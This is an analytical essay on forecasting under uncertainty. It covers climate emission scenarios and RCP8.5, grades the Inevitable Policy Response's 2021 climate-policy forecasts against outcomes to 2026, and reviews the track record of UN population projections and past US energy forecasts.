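Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, pointed out that people change what they do in response to forecasts, a problem that more data would not solve. They call this reflexive behaviour and consider it "largely intractable in the context of prediction". If a convincing forecast of 4°C of warming leads governments to cut emissions, the forecast will turn out to be wrong.

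This gives Grübler and Nakicenovic's distinction a firmer basis. Climate sensitivity may be hard to measure, but it stays the same whatever scientists publish about it. Wigley and Raper had noticed the problem too, writing that efforts to cut emissions would probably start quickly if the world began to warm rapidly and the expected damage followed. Their probabilities left this out because all their scenarios assumed no climate policy.

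A forecaster could try to include governments' reactions to warnings in the forecast, but predicting those reactions is at least as hard as answering the original question.

Dessai and Hulme said it was still unsettled whether adaptation policy needs probabilities, and that the answer depends on the decision, the timescale and the analyst's training. According to the IPCC, they also argued that any exact scenario has an infinitesimal chance of coming true, because the number of possible futures is infinite. But if a scenario stands for a cluster of similar futures, a person can reasonably judge that cluster more or less likely than another. Dessai and Hulme saw promise in combining scenarios with conditional probabilities.

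Van Vuuren and colleagues estimated probabilities for energy emissions within separate storylines. A probability for economic growth over a century is hard to give when nobody knows whether globalisation will continue. If a storyline assumes that it continues rapidly, the plausible range of growth rates narrows, and analysts can attach probabilities within that storyline. Van Vuuren's team sampled the uncertain inputs for 750 runs of an energy model. Without climate policy, emissions over the century ranged from 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon. Part of this range came from differences between the storylines and part from uncertainty within them. Income growth, population, energy demand and oil resources were among the largest sources.

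This method also avoids a fault in simpler probabilistic studies, which can combine inputs that don't belong together, such as very fast economic growth and very slow technical progress. But it gives no probability for the storylines themselves. Users still have to decide which storyline to believe, so Schneider's objection still applies.

### Testing policies across many futures

Lempert and colleagues proposed changing the order of the work. Their authors included Nakicenovic, who had already argued against guessing which outcome was likeliest. They describe the usual approach as "predict-then-act", which goes roughly as follows:

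1. Give each uncertain input a probability distribution.
2. Run a model to find the probability of each outcome.
3. Work out how good each policy's results would be on average.
4. Choose the policy with the best average.

Lempert and colleagues see two dangers in giving probabilities to future emissions under deep uncertainty. The probabilities may be inaccurate, leading a government to prepare for the wrong things. Decision-makers also tend to believe the experts whose probabilities suit their existing values and priorities, so publishing probabilities may not settle the argument. Lempert and colleagues also doubt that past trends are a safe guide to emissions in 2100, since the twentieth century differed so much from the nineteenth.

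Their alternative starts with the policies. One version of it, called robust decision making, uses a computer in these steps:

1. List the policies that are actually available.
2. Generate a large number of plausible futures, each combining one guess about how the world works with one of the policies.
3. Look for policies that do well compared with the others across most of the futures.
4. Find out what the futures in which a promising policy fails have in common.
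5. Look for cheap ways to protect against those failures.
6. Report how likely the remaining failures would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

The analysis therefore uses only a few probabilities, and only at the end. Suppose a town can build a low sea wall for £20 million or a high one for £30 million, and that a fast rise in sea level would cause £200 million of damage behind the low wall and none behind the high one. The high wall costs £10 million more, so on average it is the better choice if the chance of a fast rise is above 5%. An expert who puts the chance at 10% and one who puts it at 60% can both support the high wall without settling their disagreement.

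Lempert and colleagues' example is about how fast to cut emissions. Each strategy combined a near-term rate of cuts with indicators that would signal when to change that rate. The best choice depended mainly on the probability of drastic climate damage and the probability of a highly variable climate. The other uncertainties had little effect on it. The analysts could therefore show for which combinations of those two probabilities one strategy performed well, and for which another would be better.

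Analysts using this method must still choose the models, the range of each input and the strategies to compare, and their sense of what is politically possible can influence those choices. Lempert and colleagues admit that their approach is in many respects more subjective than predict-then-act. They advise a critical reader to ask which models, values and strategies the analysts left out. They also think predict-then-act is probably more useful where science can set firm limits to the problem, or where there are few ways to hedge.

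The method would help less in the sea-wall example if the break-even probability were 30%. The two experts would then want different walls, and the town would be back to arguing about probabilities, though it would at least know which probability to argue about. Because the method recommends a policy instead of predicting what governments will do, nobody can give it a Brier score. It leaves Schneider's forecasting question unanswered, which may be sensible for a planner but doesn't help someone who has to say how warm 2100 will be.

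### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Users later did much of what Schneider had expected. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a review that the US government's climate research programme published in 2007, found that most later analyses had used only two or three of the 40 scenarios. Nearly all analyses that drew on the six scenarios the IPCC had published in 1992 had used just one or two. This was partly because running a large climate model many times is expensive. Probabilities would have given researchers a better basis for choosing which scenarios to run.

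The same review argued that scenario writers can't avoid judging likelihood. They include a scenario only if they think it likely enough to be worth the effort, and users may take its inclusion as a sign that it is probable. Users also tend to treat the middle of three scenarios as the forecast, which is why many scenario writers prefer an even number.

Many users of a later set of scenarios took the highest one, RCP8.5, as the forecast. In RCP8.5, human-caused forcing reaches about 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100, enough to warm the world by more than 4°C. Researchers designed it as a high-emissions case. But Hausfather (2019) explained in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* that a sizeable share of climate-impact studies relied on it, and that people frequently called it "business as usual". That label suggested it was the likely result if societies made no concerted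 effort to cut emissions. Critics pointed out that it assumed a dramatic expansion in coal use.

Hausfather and the climate researcher Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in January 2020 that the label "business as usual" was misleading, as the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) recounts. In response, Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase but did not think this would change much of substance. The climate scientist Michael Mann (2020) was more critical in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. He noted that a newspaper columnist had already used an earlier article by Hausfather, which put expected warming under business as usual at about 3°C, to dismiss the need for rapid cuts. This looks like an example of people welcoming the probabilities that suit their views, as Lempert and colleagues had warned.

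Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the scenario itself. They argued in 2020 that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of those in RCP8.5, and that it was also the best match up to the middle of the century under current and stated policies. When Hausfather and Peters disagreed, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) called RCP8.5 "neither problematic nor misleading" in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*. The 1% match is weak evidence about emissions in 2100, because scenarios that end very differently can have similar total emissions over their first fifteen years.

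RCP8.5 can be useful even if it is unlikely. The advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform's *RCP 8.5 Is Fine, Actually* accepts that such high emissions are unlikely but considers the scenario important for studying future impacts, particularly at a local scale. *Global-Change Scenarios* makes a similar point about extreme cases in general, noting that safety regulators routinely study dangers they think have much less than a 1% chance of happening. A hydrologist can use RCP8.5 to study how a river would behave in a very hot world without expecting that much warming. But a council deciding how much to spend on flood defences needs to know that the scenario is unlikely, and the label "business as usual" implies that it is likely.

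### Probabilities that allow for policy

Schneider predicted in 2003 that probabilistic studies of emissions would be "the wave of the future", but that their results would remain "controversial and assumption-bound" for a considerable time. Both predictions were correct. The main change since the first studies is that researchers have tried to include climate policy.

Raftery, Zimmer and colleagues, in *Less than 2 °C warming by 2100 unlikely* (2017), split emissions into three parts:

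emissions = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (emissions ÷ GDP)

In round numbers, 8 billion people producing $12,500 each a year, at 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per dollar, would emit 40 billion tonnes a year. If the economy grew by 2% a year and the carbon dioxide per dollar fell by 2% a year, emissions would stay roughly level. Raftery and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data from 1960 to 2010 and projected each of these three factors forward. Their median was 3.2°C of warming by 2100, with a 90% range of 2.0–4.9°C. Past policies affect the result because they have reduced the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar. The model in effect assumes that policy will keep having about the same effect, so its projections don't account for a sharp change in policy.

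A 2021 update by Liu and Raftery shows how much that assumption matters. On existing trends, they gave the world a 5% chance of staying below 2°C. If every country met its 2030 pledge and kept cutting emissions at the same rate afterwards, the chance rose to 26%.

Resources for the Future, an American research institute, asked ten experts for probability ranges for future emissions that included their own expectations about climate policy. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2021), by Rennert, Prest and colleagues, describes the resulting projections. The US Environmental Protection Agency later used the projections to estimate the damage done by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. This is close to what Schneider had asked for, a probability from specialists that an official can use in a calculation.

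Moore, Lacasse and colleagues went further in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (2022) by modelling the political response. In their model, warming affects public opinion, opinion affects policy, and policy affects emissions and the cost of clean technology. Emissions and technology costs then affect opinion and later policy. They used past data to rule out some settings and then simulated 100,000 futures. These fell into five groups, with warming of 1.8°C to 3.6°C in 2100. Public perceptions of climate change, the cost and effectiveness of technology, and the responsiveness of political institutions explained much of the difference.

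Dessai and Hulme had called this kind of behaviour largely intractable, and the model is an attempt to deal with it. But it greatly simplifies politics, and past data only partly determine its settings. The share of the 100,000 runs that end in each group is a probability only if the researchers chose the right ranges for whatever the data don't determine. It will be decades before anyone can score the model's forecasts for 2100.

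Ho and colleagues tested whether specialists regard the scenarios as equally likely. In their first study they recruited 44 people at a workshop in Venice, two-thirds of whom had worked on the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, a newer family of scenarios that also came without probabilities. They divided possible emissions in 2100 into six ranges and asked participants which range in each of the 15 possible pairs was more likely, and by how much. Comparing pairs avoids the common error of giving separate outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. In an earlier study, delegates to the 2015 Paris climate summit had made that error to an extreme degree, which supports Schneider's worry about leaving users to assign the probabilities.

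The participants assumed that climate policy would be mild at best. Ho and colleagues dropped six whose answers were too inconsistent. Among the rest, the typical central estimate for 2100 was about 54 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly half the level in RCP8.5. The experts considered some levels of emissions more likely than others, but they disagreed widely. So Schneider was right that specialists had useful opinions about likelihood that the published scenarios left out, though Grübler and Nakicenovic were also right that there was no agreed probability to publish.

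Van Vuuren and Riahi (2014) argued in a presentation that somebody always has to judge likelihood, and that the question is when and by whom. The scenarios for the IPCC's seventh assessment support their argument. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (2026), van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out seven scenarios for climate modellers to run. They left out emissions as high as those in the successor to RCP8.5, which they now consider implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have grown more slowly. Climate policy is an institutional response that the scenarios of 2000 excluded by design. The scenario writers have now made a judgement about likelihood that their predecessors refused to make, although they give no numerical probabilities for the seven scenarios.

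## Forecasts of climate policy, 2019 to 2026

The IPCC's scenario writers left future climate policy out of their forecasts, but investors had reason to want it included, because a carbon tax or a ban on petrol cars can sharply lower the value of the companies they own. In 2018 Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-supported investor body, commissioned a consortium of consultants to forecast which climate policies governments would adopt and when. The consortium and its project are both called the Inevitable Policy Response. The consortium published its first forecast in 2019 and a fuller one in 2021. Some of the deadlines in the 2021 forecast have now passed.

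The consortium argued that governments had put off action for so long that they would eventually have to act abruptly. It expected a forceful response by 2025 "precisely because climate policy has been so delayed", in the words of TCFD Hub (2021), a website on climate-related financial reporting. The date came from the Paris Agreement, under which countries submit new pledges every five years and each round should be stronger than the last, a process the consortium called the ratchet. A 2023 review would show how far countries were from their goals, and the next pledges were due in 2025. The consortium's *New 2021 Forecast Policy Scenario from IPR shows rapid policy acceleration* (Inevitable Policy Response, 2021) called a dramatic acceleration by 2025 "likely" and gave the world a one in two chance of holding warming to 1.8°C.

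### From expert survey to forecast

The 2021 forecast covered 21 countries, which produced 77% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Inevitable Policy Response (2021) describes the method, which went roughly as follows:

1. Start from the 2019 forecast for each country.
2. Review the policies adopted since then.
3. Assess what would help or hinder further action, such as public opinion, the cost of clean technology and the strength of heavy industry.
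4. Ask more than 200 experts in national climate policy how ambitious each policy would be and when the government would announce it.
5. Revise the forecast and sort countries into tiers with shared deadlines.

The consortium's team made the final judgement and did not always follow the survey. On new coal plants in India, for example, the experts' answers pointed to no change from 2019, but the team moved India up to the most ambitious tier. The experts had become more pessimistic about Vietnam, but the team did not change its forecast.

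The consortium raised 48% of its 124 forecasts and lowered only 6%, according to PRI, which called the result a "high conviction, probabilistic policy forecast". But the ten headline forecasts have no probabilities attached, so nobody can give them a Brier score. *The Inevitable Policy Response* (Fulton and Ling, 2021) introduced the forecasts in March 2021. Fulton and Ling thought Joe Biden's recent election as US president and China's recent promise to reach net zero emissions by 2060 had borne out the thesis.

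### The ten headline forecasts

The consortium reissued its ten headline forecasts in October 2021, shortly before that year's UN climate summit. The table paraphrases the list in Inevitable Policy Response (2021) and gives each forecast a grade as of late 2026.

| Forecast | Date | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Border carbon charges spread and could lead the US to announce a national carbon price | 2025 | No US carbon price, but the hedge prevents a clear grade |
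| EU policy supports a carbon price of $75 a tonne | 2030 | Open |
| India has already ended investment in new coal plants | 2021 | Wrong |
| China stops building coal plants | After 2025 | Wrong |
| The US ends coal power | 2030 | Open, but US policy has moved the other way |
| The US adopts a binding standard of 100% clean power for 2040 | None for adoption | Open, but US policy has moved the other way |
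| China, France, Germany, Italy and South Korea end sales of fossil-fuel cars and vans | 2035 | Open |
| Major industrial economies require new industrial plants to be low-carbon | 2040 | Open |
| The US, Canada, Australia and other big producers have comprehensive policies on farm emissions | 2025 | Probably wrong, at least for the US |
| Major tropical forest countries end deforestation | 2030 | Open, but a miss is likely |

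Four of the ten forecasts can be judged now, and none is a clear success. A 2021 forecast of no change would have been right about the US carbon price and coal construction in China and India.

However, the ten are not a fair sample of all 124. Fulton and Ling chose them as the most consequential forecasts and warned that some were controversial. The consortium did better on an easier question, whether governments would announce net zero targets. In March 2021 it forecast that the US, India and Australia would do so by 2023, and all three did before the end of 2021, although India chose 2070 as its target year instead of 2060, as the consortium had expected. A forecast of no change would have been wrong for all three countries. But a government can announce a distant target without passing a law or closing a power station, and Biden had already promised a net zero target in his election campaign.

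### The US carbon price and the word "could"

In October 2021 the consortium wrote that border carbon charges, which tax imports based on the emissions from making them, "could lead the United States to announce a national carbon pricing system by 2025". The US made no such announcement. As of February 2026 it had no federal carbon price, though several states had their own schemes, according to Inevitable Policy Response's *2026 Transition Forecast* (2026).

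Read literally, the October sentence can't be judged right or wrong, because it says only that the announcement could happen. The March version was firmer. It said that the announcement could come as early as 2023, "and we forecast by 2025", and that forecast was wrong. The October version dropped the words "we forecast". Investors may not have noticed the difference. IPE, a magazine for pension funds, ran the unhedged headline *US carbon price scheme announced by 2025 in new IPR-for-PRI forecast*.

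The forecast gave no probability, so its score depends on how its wording is read. If "could" meant a 30% chance, the Brier score is 0.09, which is respectable. If "we forecast" meant a 70% chance, the score is 0.49, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%.

The rest of the sentence correctly predicted that border carbon charges would "become increasingly a policy option", though this was easy to fulfil. The UK plans to introduce a charge in January 2027, and the EU's has drawn a joint protest from China and the other BRICS countries (Patel and Liu, 2026, *China Briefing 20 August 2026*).

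Fulton and Ling called a US carbon price "one of the more controversial forecasts" and explained that a bill would need 60 votes in a Senate that the Democrats controlled only through the vice-president's casting vote. They suggested that Democratic gains in the 2022 midterm elections might persuade Republicans to support carbon pricing as an alternative to piecemeal regulation. The forecast therefore depended on an election result and on how the opposing party reacted to it. Donald Trump's election in November 2024 explains little of this miss, because Biden was president until January 2025 and never announced a national carbon price.

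### Coal plants in China and India

The consortium forecast without qualification that China "will end construction of new coal fired power production after 2025". But developers there began building another 25.4 gigawatts (GW) of coal power in the first half of 2026, according to *Built for backup, contracted to run* (2026), a review by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA). A large coal-fired unit produces about 1 GW. China also brought 30 GW into operation, the most in the first half of any year since 2016, and retired only 2.7 GW. *‘Rush’ for new coal in China hits record high in 2025* (Patel, 2026) reports that developers submitted new or revived proposals for a record 161 GW in 2025, and Global Energy Monitor's *China wasted enough wind and solar to cover all new power demand* (2026) puts the total pipeline at 274 GW.

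Inevitable Policy Response (2021) gives its country-by-country reasons for the forecast under the heading "End construction of new unabated coal by 2025". That heading makes the deadline clear enough, even though "after 2025" could be read as setting no final date.

The forecast went wrong by assuming that the Chinese government would choose the cheapest option. The consortium acknowledged that the government still supported new coal plants, had recently allowed 25 provinces to build them, and had 210 GW under development. It still forecast an end to construction, because new wind and solar power was already cheaper than new coal. Carbon Brief's *Why China is still building new coal* explains that cost-efficiency does not always decide what gets built there. One reason, according to CREA, is that the authorities expect coal generators to sign annual contracts covering 60–70% of the electricity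 they delivered the year before, which protects their sales from cheaper competitors. Officials also value coal as insurance against disruption to imported fuel. The energy researcher Kevin Tu told Carbon Brief that China's coal plan for 2026–2030 is "neither a coal phase-out nor phase-down plan".

The cost argument was a fair guide to how much coal power China would use, but a poor guide to how much coal capacity it would build. In 2025 its coal capacity grew by 6% while output from coal plants fell by 1.2%, according to Carbon Brief's *New coal plants hit 10-year global high in 2025*. CREA's figures show that output rose again in the first half of 2026, by 3.4%, but coal's share of electricity still fell to 49.7%, according to *China's coal-fired power share falls below 50% for first time* (Chu, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*. An investor in coal mining might care more about output,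 and an investor in power-plant equipment more about construction.

The Indian forecast is odder because it was a claim about the present. The consortium said that policy and the prospect of market reform had "already ended further investment in new coal". In its own March document, it had put coal capacity under development in China and India at 270 GW, of which China accounted for 210 GW. That left about 60 GW in India, so a careful reader could have questioned the claim when it appeared.

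Later evidence rules out the idea that investment ended in 2021. The Indian government has told Parliament that it plans another 97 GW of coal and lignite capacity by 2034–35, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Plans to Develop 97 GW Coal, Lignite-Based Thermal Power Generation Capacity*. S&P Global reports a ministry figure of 39.55 GW under construction, while Sharma (2026), in *India saw 27.9 GW of new, reactivated coal plant proposals in 2025*, gives Global Energy Monitor's count of 23.5 GW. The proposals in Sharma's title are further evidence of continued investment. The forecast was also one of those where the team had overruled its survey.

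### Farm emissions and the forecasts still open

The grade for the farm emissions forecast depends on what counts as a policy. The headline forecast was "comprehensive mitigation policy in place by 2025", but the forecast in the detailed tables was only for nationwide market incentives that encourage farmers to cut emissions. Australia already had a voluntary scheme of that kind when the consortium made the forecast, so it needed no new policy to meet the looser definition. The consortium's only stated reason for its US forecast was an objective in Biden's campaign plan. By 2025 the federal government was cancelling climate grants and dismantling climate rules, so the headline forecast is very hard to defend for the US. The consortium's 2026 review does not grade the farm emissions forecast, though it has sections on forests and protected land.

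Most of the evidence on the six open forecasts comes from the consortium's February 2026 tables. Trump has reversed Biden's goal of 100% clean power by 2035, and the consortium's experts now expect the US to reach 90% in the early 2050s. A later government could still adopt a standard for 2040, though it would have very little time to close every coal plant by 2030.

The car forecast has more support. EU law, as the consortium described it in February, requires new cars to emit no carbon dioxide from 2035, with an exception for some synthetic fuels. South Korea has discussed a 2035 goal but has not committed to an end date for petrol cars. In China, electric cars account for more than half of new sales. Yet the experts expect zero-emission vehicles to pass 90% of sales only in 2040–44 in France and Germany and in 2050–54 in Italy, so they evidently doubt that the EU rule will hold.

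The remaining three range from possible to unlikely:

- **EU carbon price.** It was $48 a tonne in March 2021, and the EU is extending its carbon market to shipping and buildings. The forecast is about policy that keeps the price at $75, so a high market price in 2030 would not be enough to prove it right.
- **Industry.** The headline names China among the countries that will require low-carbon plants by 2040, but the consortium's March table gives 2050 for China. Someone grading the forecast in 2040 will have to choose between them.
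- **Deforestation.** The experts now expect Brazil and Indonesia to end net deforestation by the end of the 2030s. Even that would fall short of the forecast, because net deforestation subtracts new forest from what is lost.

### The consortium's own review

In February 2026 the consortium reviewed six years of forecasts. It wrote that its thesis "so far" had proved correct, and cited more than 600 climate policy announcements and actions it had tracked in the G20 over four years. It conceded that 2025 and that year's UN summit in Brazil "did not deliver the policy ratchet IPR had predicted", and blamed the US election for changing American and international climate policy. It also said it had been too optimistic about deforestation.

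The thesis the consortium declared correct is weaker than the one it published in 2021. It had forecast a forceful policy response by 2025, but the review describes the original idea as "a policy response of some kind" within a decade. Governments already had 64 carbon pricing schemes in place in 2021, so it was easy to predict that some response would continue.

According to the review, the "overwhelming majority" of the policies it tracked outside the US matched the forecast. Separate figures give this some support, although they also come from the consortium. Eco-Business' *As COP30 approaches, US policy reversals are slowing global climate momentum* (2025) reports that, compared with a year earlier, total announcements in the third quarter of 2025 rose by 30%, supportive policies fell by 7.5% and policies that slowed the transition rose by 575%. If those two categories cover everything,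 reversals went from about 6% of announcements to about a third. The US accounted for 70% of the reversals, so other countries' reversals made up roughly a tenth of all announcements. Australia and India also slowed down sharply. Some reversals are harmless. Jakob Thomä, the project's director, pointed out that Germany had cut support for rooftop solar because panels had become so cheap.

But counting announcements is a poor test of the forecasts, because the count omits policies that the consortium predicted and no government announced. The absence of a US carbon price, for example, does not lower the share of tracked policies that match the forecast. A proper test would check what happened to each of the 124 forecasts from 2021.

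The consortium's central estimate of warming stayed around 1.8°C from 2019 to 2024 and moved towards 2°C after the 2024 elections, a smaller change than its record on individual policies might suggest. The estimate is close to Climate Action Tracker's most optimistic case and well below its figure for current policies, so it still depends on governments doing much more than they have so far.

### "Some response" and "this law by this date"

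The thesis could be nearly certain while most of the specific forecasts were improbable. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a government wants to act on emissions, a 40% chance that it then chooses a carbon price, a 30% chance that the legislature agrees, and a 70% chance that all this happens before the deadline. The probability of a carbon price by that date is

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.07, or 7%.

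If 100 possible measures in various countries each had an independent 7% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.93¹⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. The numbers are invented, and real policies are not independent, but the example shows why evidence that some measure will pass is weak evidence that any particular one will. Growing concern about climate change, for instance, makes some kind of action more likely but doesn't show whether a particular senate will pass a particular bill.

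The broad claim is also less useful, because an investor deciding whether to sell shares in a coal company needs to know which country will act, how, and roughly when. Fulton and Ling acknowledged this when they wrote that "exactly what, when and how remains the issue".

The US election helps to explain the weak ratchet, the record number of reversals and the poor outlook for the forecasts of American coal and clean power. These failures share one cause, so they should not count as separate misses. The coal forecasts for China and India failed for other reasons. But the date of the election was known in advance. A forecast made in 2021 of American policy up to 2030 had to allow for at least two presidential elections, and the consortium's own notes on Australia recorded that one government introduced a carbon price in 2011 and its successor repealed it in 2014 after campaigning to do so.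 The consortium seems instead to have adjusted to each election after it happened, raising its forecasts after Biden won and lowering them after Trump did.

The consortium's position may have encouraged optimism about policy. It existed to warn investors about a risk that it believed markets were ignoring, and its name committed it to the conclusion. Sustainable Investor's *Investors must brace for policy tsunami* quotes Sean Kidney of the Climate Bonds Initiative, who told investors at an event held jointly with the consortium that they could be "100% certain" of a wave of policies if major economies were going to halve emissions by 2030. His statement is easy to mistake for an unconditional forecast. Warning investors about a policy with only a 20% chance of being adopted can be worthwhile, since they may lose heavily if it is, but the consortium presented its forecasts as the most likely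 outcomes.

The consortium has since changed what it forecasts. Inevitable Policy Response (2026) explains that the consortium now relies entirely on a survey, this time of 375 experts, and publishes their median answers in five-year bands. Most of the questions now ask when clean sources will supply 90% of a country's electricity, or when 90% of new cars will be zero-emission, rather than what a government will enact. These aggregate quantities can change as technology costs fall, even when a government does not pass the expected law.

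## World population and energy use

The Inevitable Policy Response switched from forecasting laws to forecasting totals, but some totals are much harder to forecast than others. World population and American energy use both depend on the choices of millions of families and firms, not on the decision of any institution. Demographers have usually forecast world population well, while energy analysts have often been badly wrong, even about a single rich country with good statistics.

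### How demographers project a population

The standard technique is the cohort-component method. A cohort is a group of people born in the same period, and the components are births, deaths and migration. The forecaster starts with the number of people at each age and then does the following:

1. Move each age group forward in time and subtract the people expected to die.
2. Multiply the number of women of childbearing age by an expected birth rate to get the number of newborns.
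3. Add the expected immigrants and subtract the expected emigrants.
4. Start again from the new population.

Suppose a country has 90 million people, half of them female, and a forecaster projects its population in 25-year steps. In each step, 95% of people under 25 and 90% of those aged 25 to 49 survive, and nobody lives past 75. Females now under 25 will have all the children born over the next 25 years, two each, and all those children survive the period. One million immigrants arrive.

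| Age | Now | In 25 years | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | 40 million | 40 million | 20 million women × 2 children |
| 25–49 | 30 million | 39 million | 95% of 40 million, plus 1 million immigrants |
| 50–74 | 20 million | 27 million | 90% of 30 million |
| Total | 90 million | 106 million | |

The population grows by 16 million even though women are having slightly fewer children than they need to replace themselves. Immigration accounts for only 1 million of this. The rest comes from what demographers call momentum, in which large young generations replace smaller old ones as they age.

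Suppose the forecaster had expected 2.5 children per woman instead of 2. The forecast birth rate would be 25% too high, but the forecast total after 25 years would be 116 million, only 9% too high, because the error affects only the youngest group. After 50 years the extra children would have had children of their own, and the total would be 28% too high. The US National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) also found that uncertainty in real forecasts compounds very little for about 25 years, roughly one generation.

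The UN does this calculation for 237 countries and areas, one year of age and one calendar year at a time. According to the methodology report for *World Population Prospects 2024*, the UN runs it 2,000 times for each country, with different paths for fertility, life expectancy and migration, to get a range as well as a central figure.

### The UN's record on the world total

In 1958 the UN forecast that the world would have 6.28 billion people in 2000. This was 3.6% higher than the UN's 1998 estimate of 6.06 billion, which the National Research Council used for comparison. Later UN forecasts for 2000 were between 1% and 7% too high, and only the 1968 forecast was off by more than 4%.

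A small percentage error in a total can make a forecaster look more skilled than they are, as the imaginary demographer's 3% error did earlier. But the world had only about 2.9 billion people in 1958, so the UN was forecasting that the population would more than double, and it overestimated the growth by only about 7%. Its skill against a baseline of no change was above 0.99, and even the 1968 forecast scored about 0.97. That baseline is very easy to beat when a population is growing fast, but the energy forecasts below show that experts can still fail to beat it.

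Hannah Ritchie reached a similar verdict in Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023). Most of the projections since 1968 were within 1–2% of the latest estimates, and none was off by more than 5%. Much of the difference from the 7% error above probably arises because the UN has since raised its estimate of the population in 2000 to about 6.15 billion, which reduces the error of an old forecast that was too high. Ritchie also notes that forecasts from the 1950s often missed by more than 10%, so the 1958 forecast was unusually accurate for its decade.

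The National Research Council gives three reasons for the small errors. Most people alive today will still be alive in three or four decades, demographers have become fairly good at predicting broad trends in births and deaths, and errors for different countries partly cancel out. The errors did not cancel completely, since every forecast for 2000 was too high. One major reason was that fertility fell faster than expected in several countries during the 1990s.

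### Countries and starting counts

Forecasts for individual countries are much less accurate. The National Research Council found that the average error across countries, regardless of direction, was under 5% for forecasts five years ahead and 17% for forecasts 30 years ahead. Some forecasts missed by more than 50%. Forecasts 20 years ahead missed by an average of 19% for countries with fewer than a million people, but only 4% for those with more than 100 million. Forecasters take more care over the largest countries, which also account for most of the world total.

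The errors are also concentrated among the youngest and oldest people. For Europe and North America, forecasts 15 years ahead had 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people aged 80 or over, whereas forecasts of the number aged 15 to 64 were usually within 2% for the major world regions. A ministry planning schools or care homes therefore faces much more uncertainty than there is in the forecast of the national total.

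Some of the error in population forecasts comes from the starting count, because nobody knows exactly how many people are alive. Nigeria's 1991 census lowered estimates of its population by almost 30%. The demographer Nico Keilman found that wrong starting counts explained the unusually large errors in forecasts of Asia's age structure. The National Research Council found that starting counts were off by about 3% on average, and that these errors accounted for at least 60% of the bias in five-year forecasts but only about 10% in 30-year ones.

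An error in the starting population can make an accurate forecast of growth look wrong. The UN's 2022 revision expected the world to gain 144 million people between mid-2022 and mid-2024. In *World population revised upwards again*, the campaign group The Overpopulation Project calculates that the forecast was wrong by 30% of that growth, or about 43 million people. But in 2024 the UN also raised its estimate for 2022, from about 7.98 billion to 8.02 billion. Measured from the new starting point, the population grew by about 141 million, close to the forecast. The UN had underestimated the number of people already alive in 2022, and its published ranges did not reflect this risk because they leave out uncertainty in the starting population.

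### The 2024 revision and the date of the peak

In its latest revision, from 2024, the UN expects the world population to rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. It attributes 79% of the growth up to 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to momentum. It estimates momentum by calculating how the population would change if fertility moved immediately to the replacement level, death rates stayed the same and migration stopped.

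The UN now gives an 80% probability that world population will peak before 2100, compared with about 30% a decade earlier, and expects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did then. As recently as 2019, it expected slow growth to continue into the next century. The forecast changed partly because fertility in some of the largest countries, particularly China, has been lower than the UN expected.

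Some researchers think the UN's projection is still too high. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author expect world population to peak at only 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News's *Global fertility may fall below replacement level for the first time in 2026* (2026). They assume fertility will keep declining because they found no country where it had clearly stabilised over the long term. The UN instead assumes fertility will recover slightly in countries where women have fewer than two children on average.

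The UN's figures imply a population of nearly 10 billion in the mid-2050s, about 10% more than the rival forecast. That is a large difference for a forecast 30 years ahead, and the relative difference in expected growth is larger still, at about 1.8 billion people compared with 0.8 billion. Population momentum does not guarantee the UN's figure, because the momentum calculation assumes replacement-level fertility. If women have far fewer children than that, the population will grow by less than 1.4 billion.

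### Births in China after 2015

In October 2015 the Chinese government announced that all couples could have two children, ending the one-child policy. Officials expected births to surge. In November, Wang Pei'an, a deputy head of the national family planning commission, said births would exceed 20 million in the peak year. A government plan published in January 2017 assumed that fertility would reach 1.8 children per woman by 2020.

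China's statistics bureau counted 16.6 million births in 2015. It first reported 17.9 million for 2016 and later revised that to 18.8 million. Births have fallen in most years since, to 15.2 million in 2018, 12.0 million in 2020 and 7.9 million in 2025. From 2018 onwards, a forecast that births would stay at their 2015 level would have been closer than the official forecast.

The officials had some warning. Two years earlier the government had allowed a second child if either parent was an only child. About 11 million couples qualified, but fewer than 2 million had applied by the autumn of 2015, and births that year were lower than in 2014. Officials also knew that the number of women in their twenties would soon shrink, since those women had already been born. But they misjudged how many couples wanted a second child, and so how families would respond to a decision the government had already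 made.

The same plan forecast that China would have 1.42 billion people in 2020. The census found 1.41 billion, so the forecast was less than 1% too high, even though the assumed fertility rate was almost 40% above the actual rate of 1.3. But the population began to fall in 2022 and was about 1.405 billion by the end of 2025, so the plan's forecast of 1.45 billion for 2030 is very unlikely to come true.

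These missing births matter more at longer horizons. In 2019 the UN expected China to have about 1.07 billion people in 2100. By 2024 it expected 633 million, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). The estimate had fallen by about 40% in five years, while China's actual population had barely changed.

### Forecasts of American energy use in 2000

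Many energy analysts in the 1960s and 1970s made forecasts that ran to 2000. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, compared several of these with actual American energy use in 2000, about 103 exajoules (EJ; one exajoule is a billion billion joules).

| Forecast | Made in | Energy use in 2000 | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, middle case | 1963 | 141 EJ | 37% |
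| Dupree and West, US government | Before the 1973 oil embargo | 201 EJ | 95% |
| Dupree, revised | 1975 | 172 EJ | 67% |
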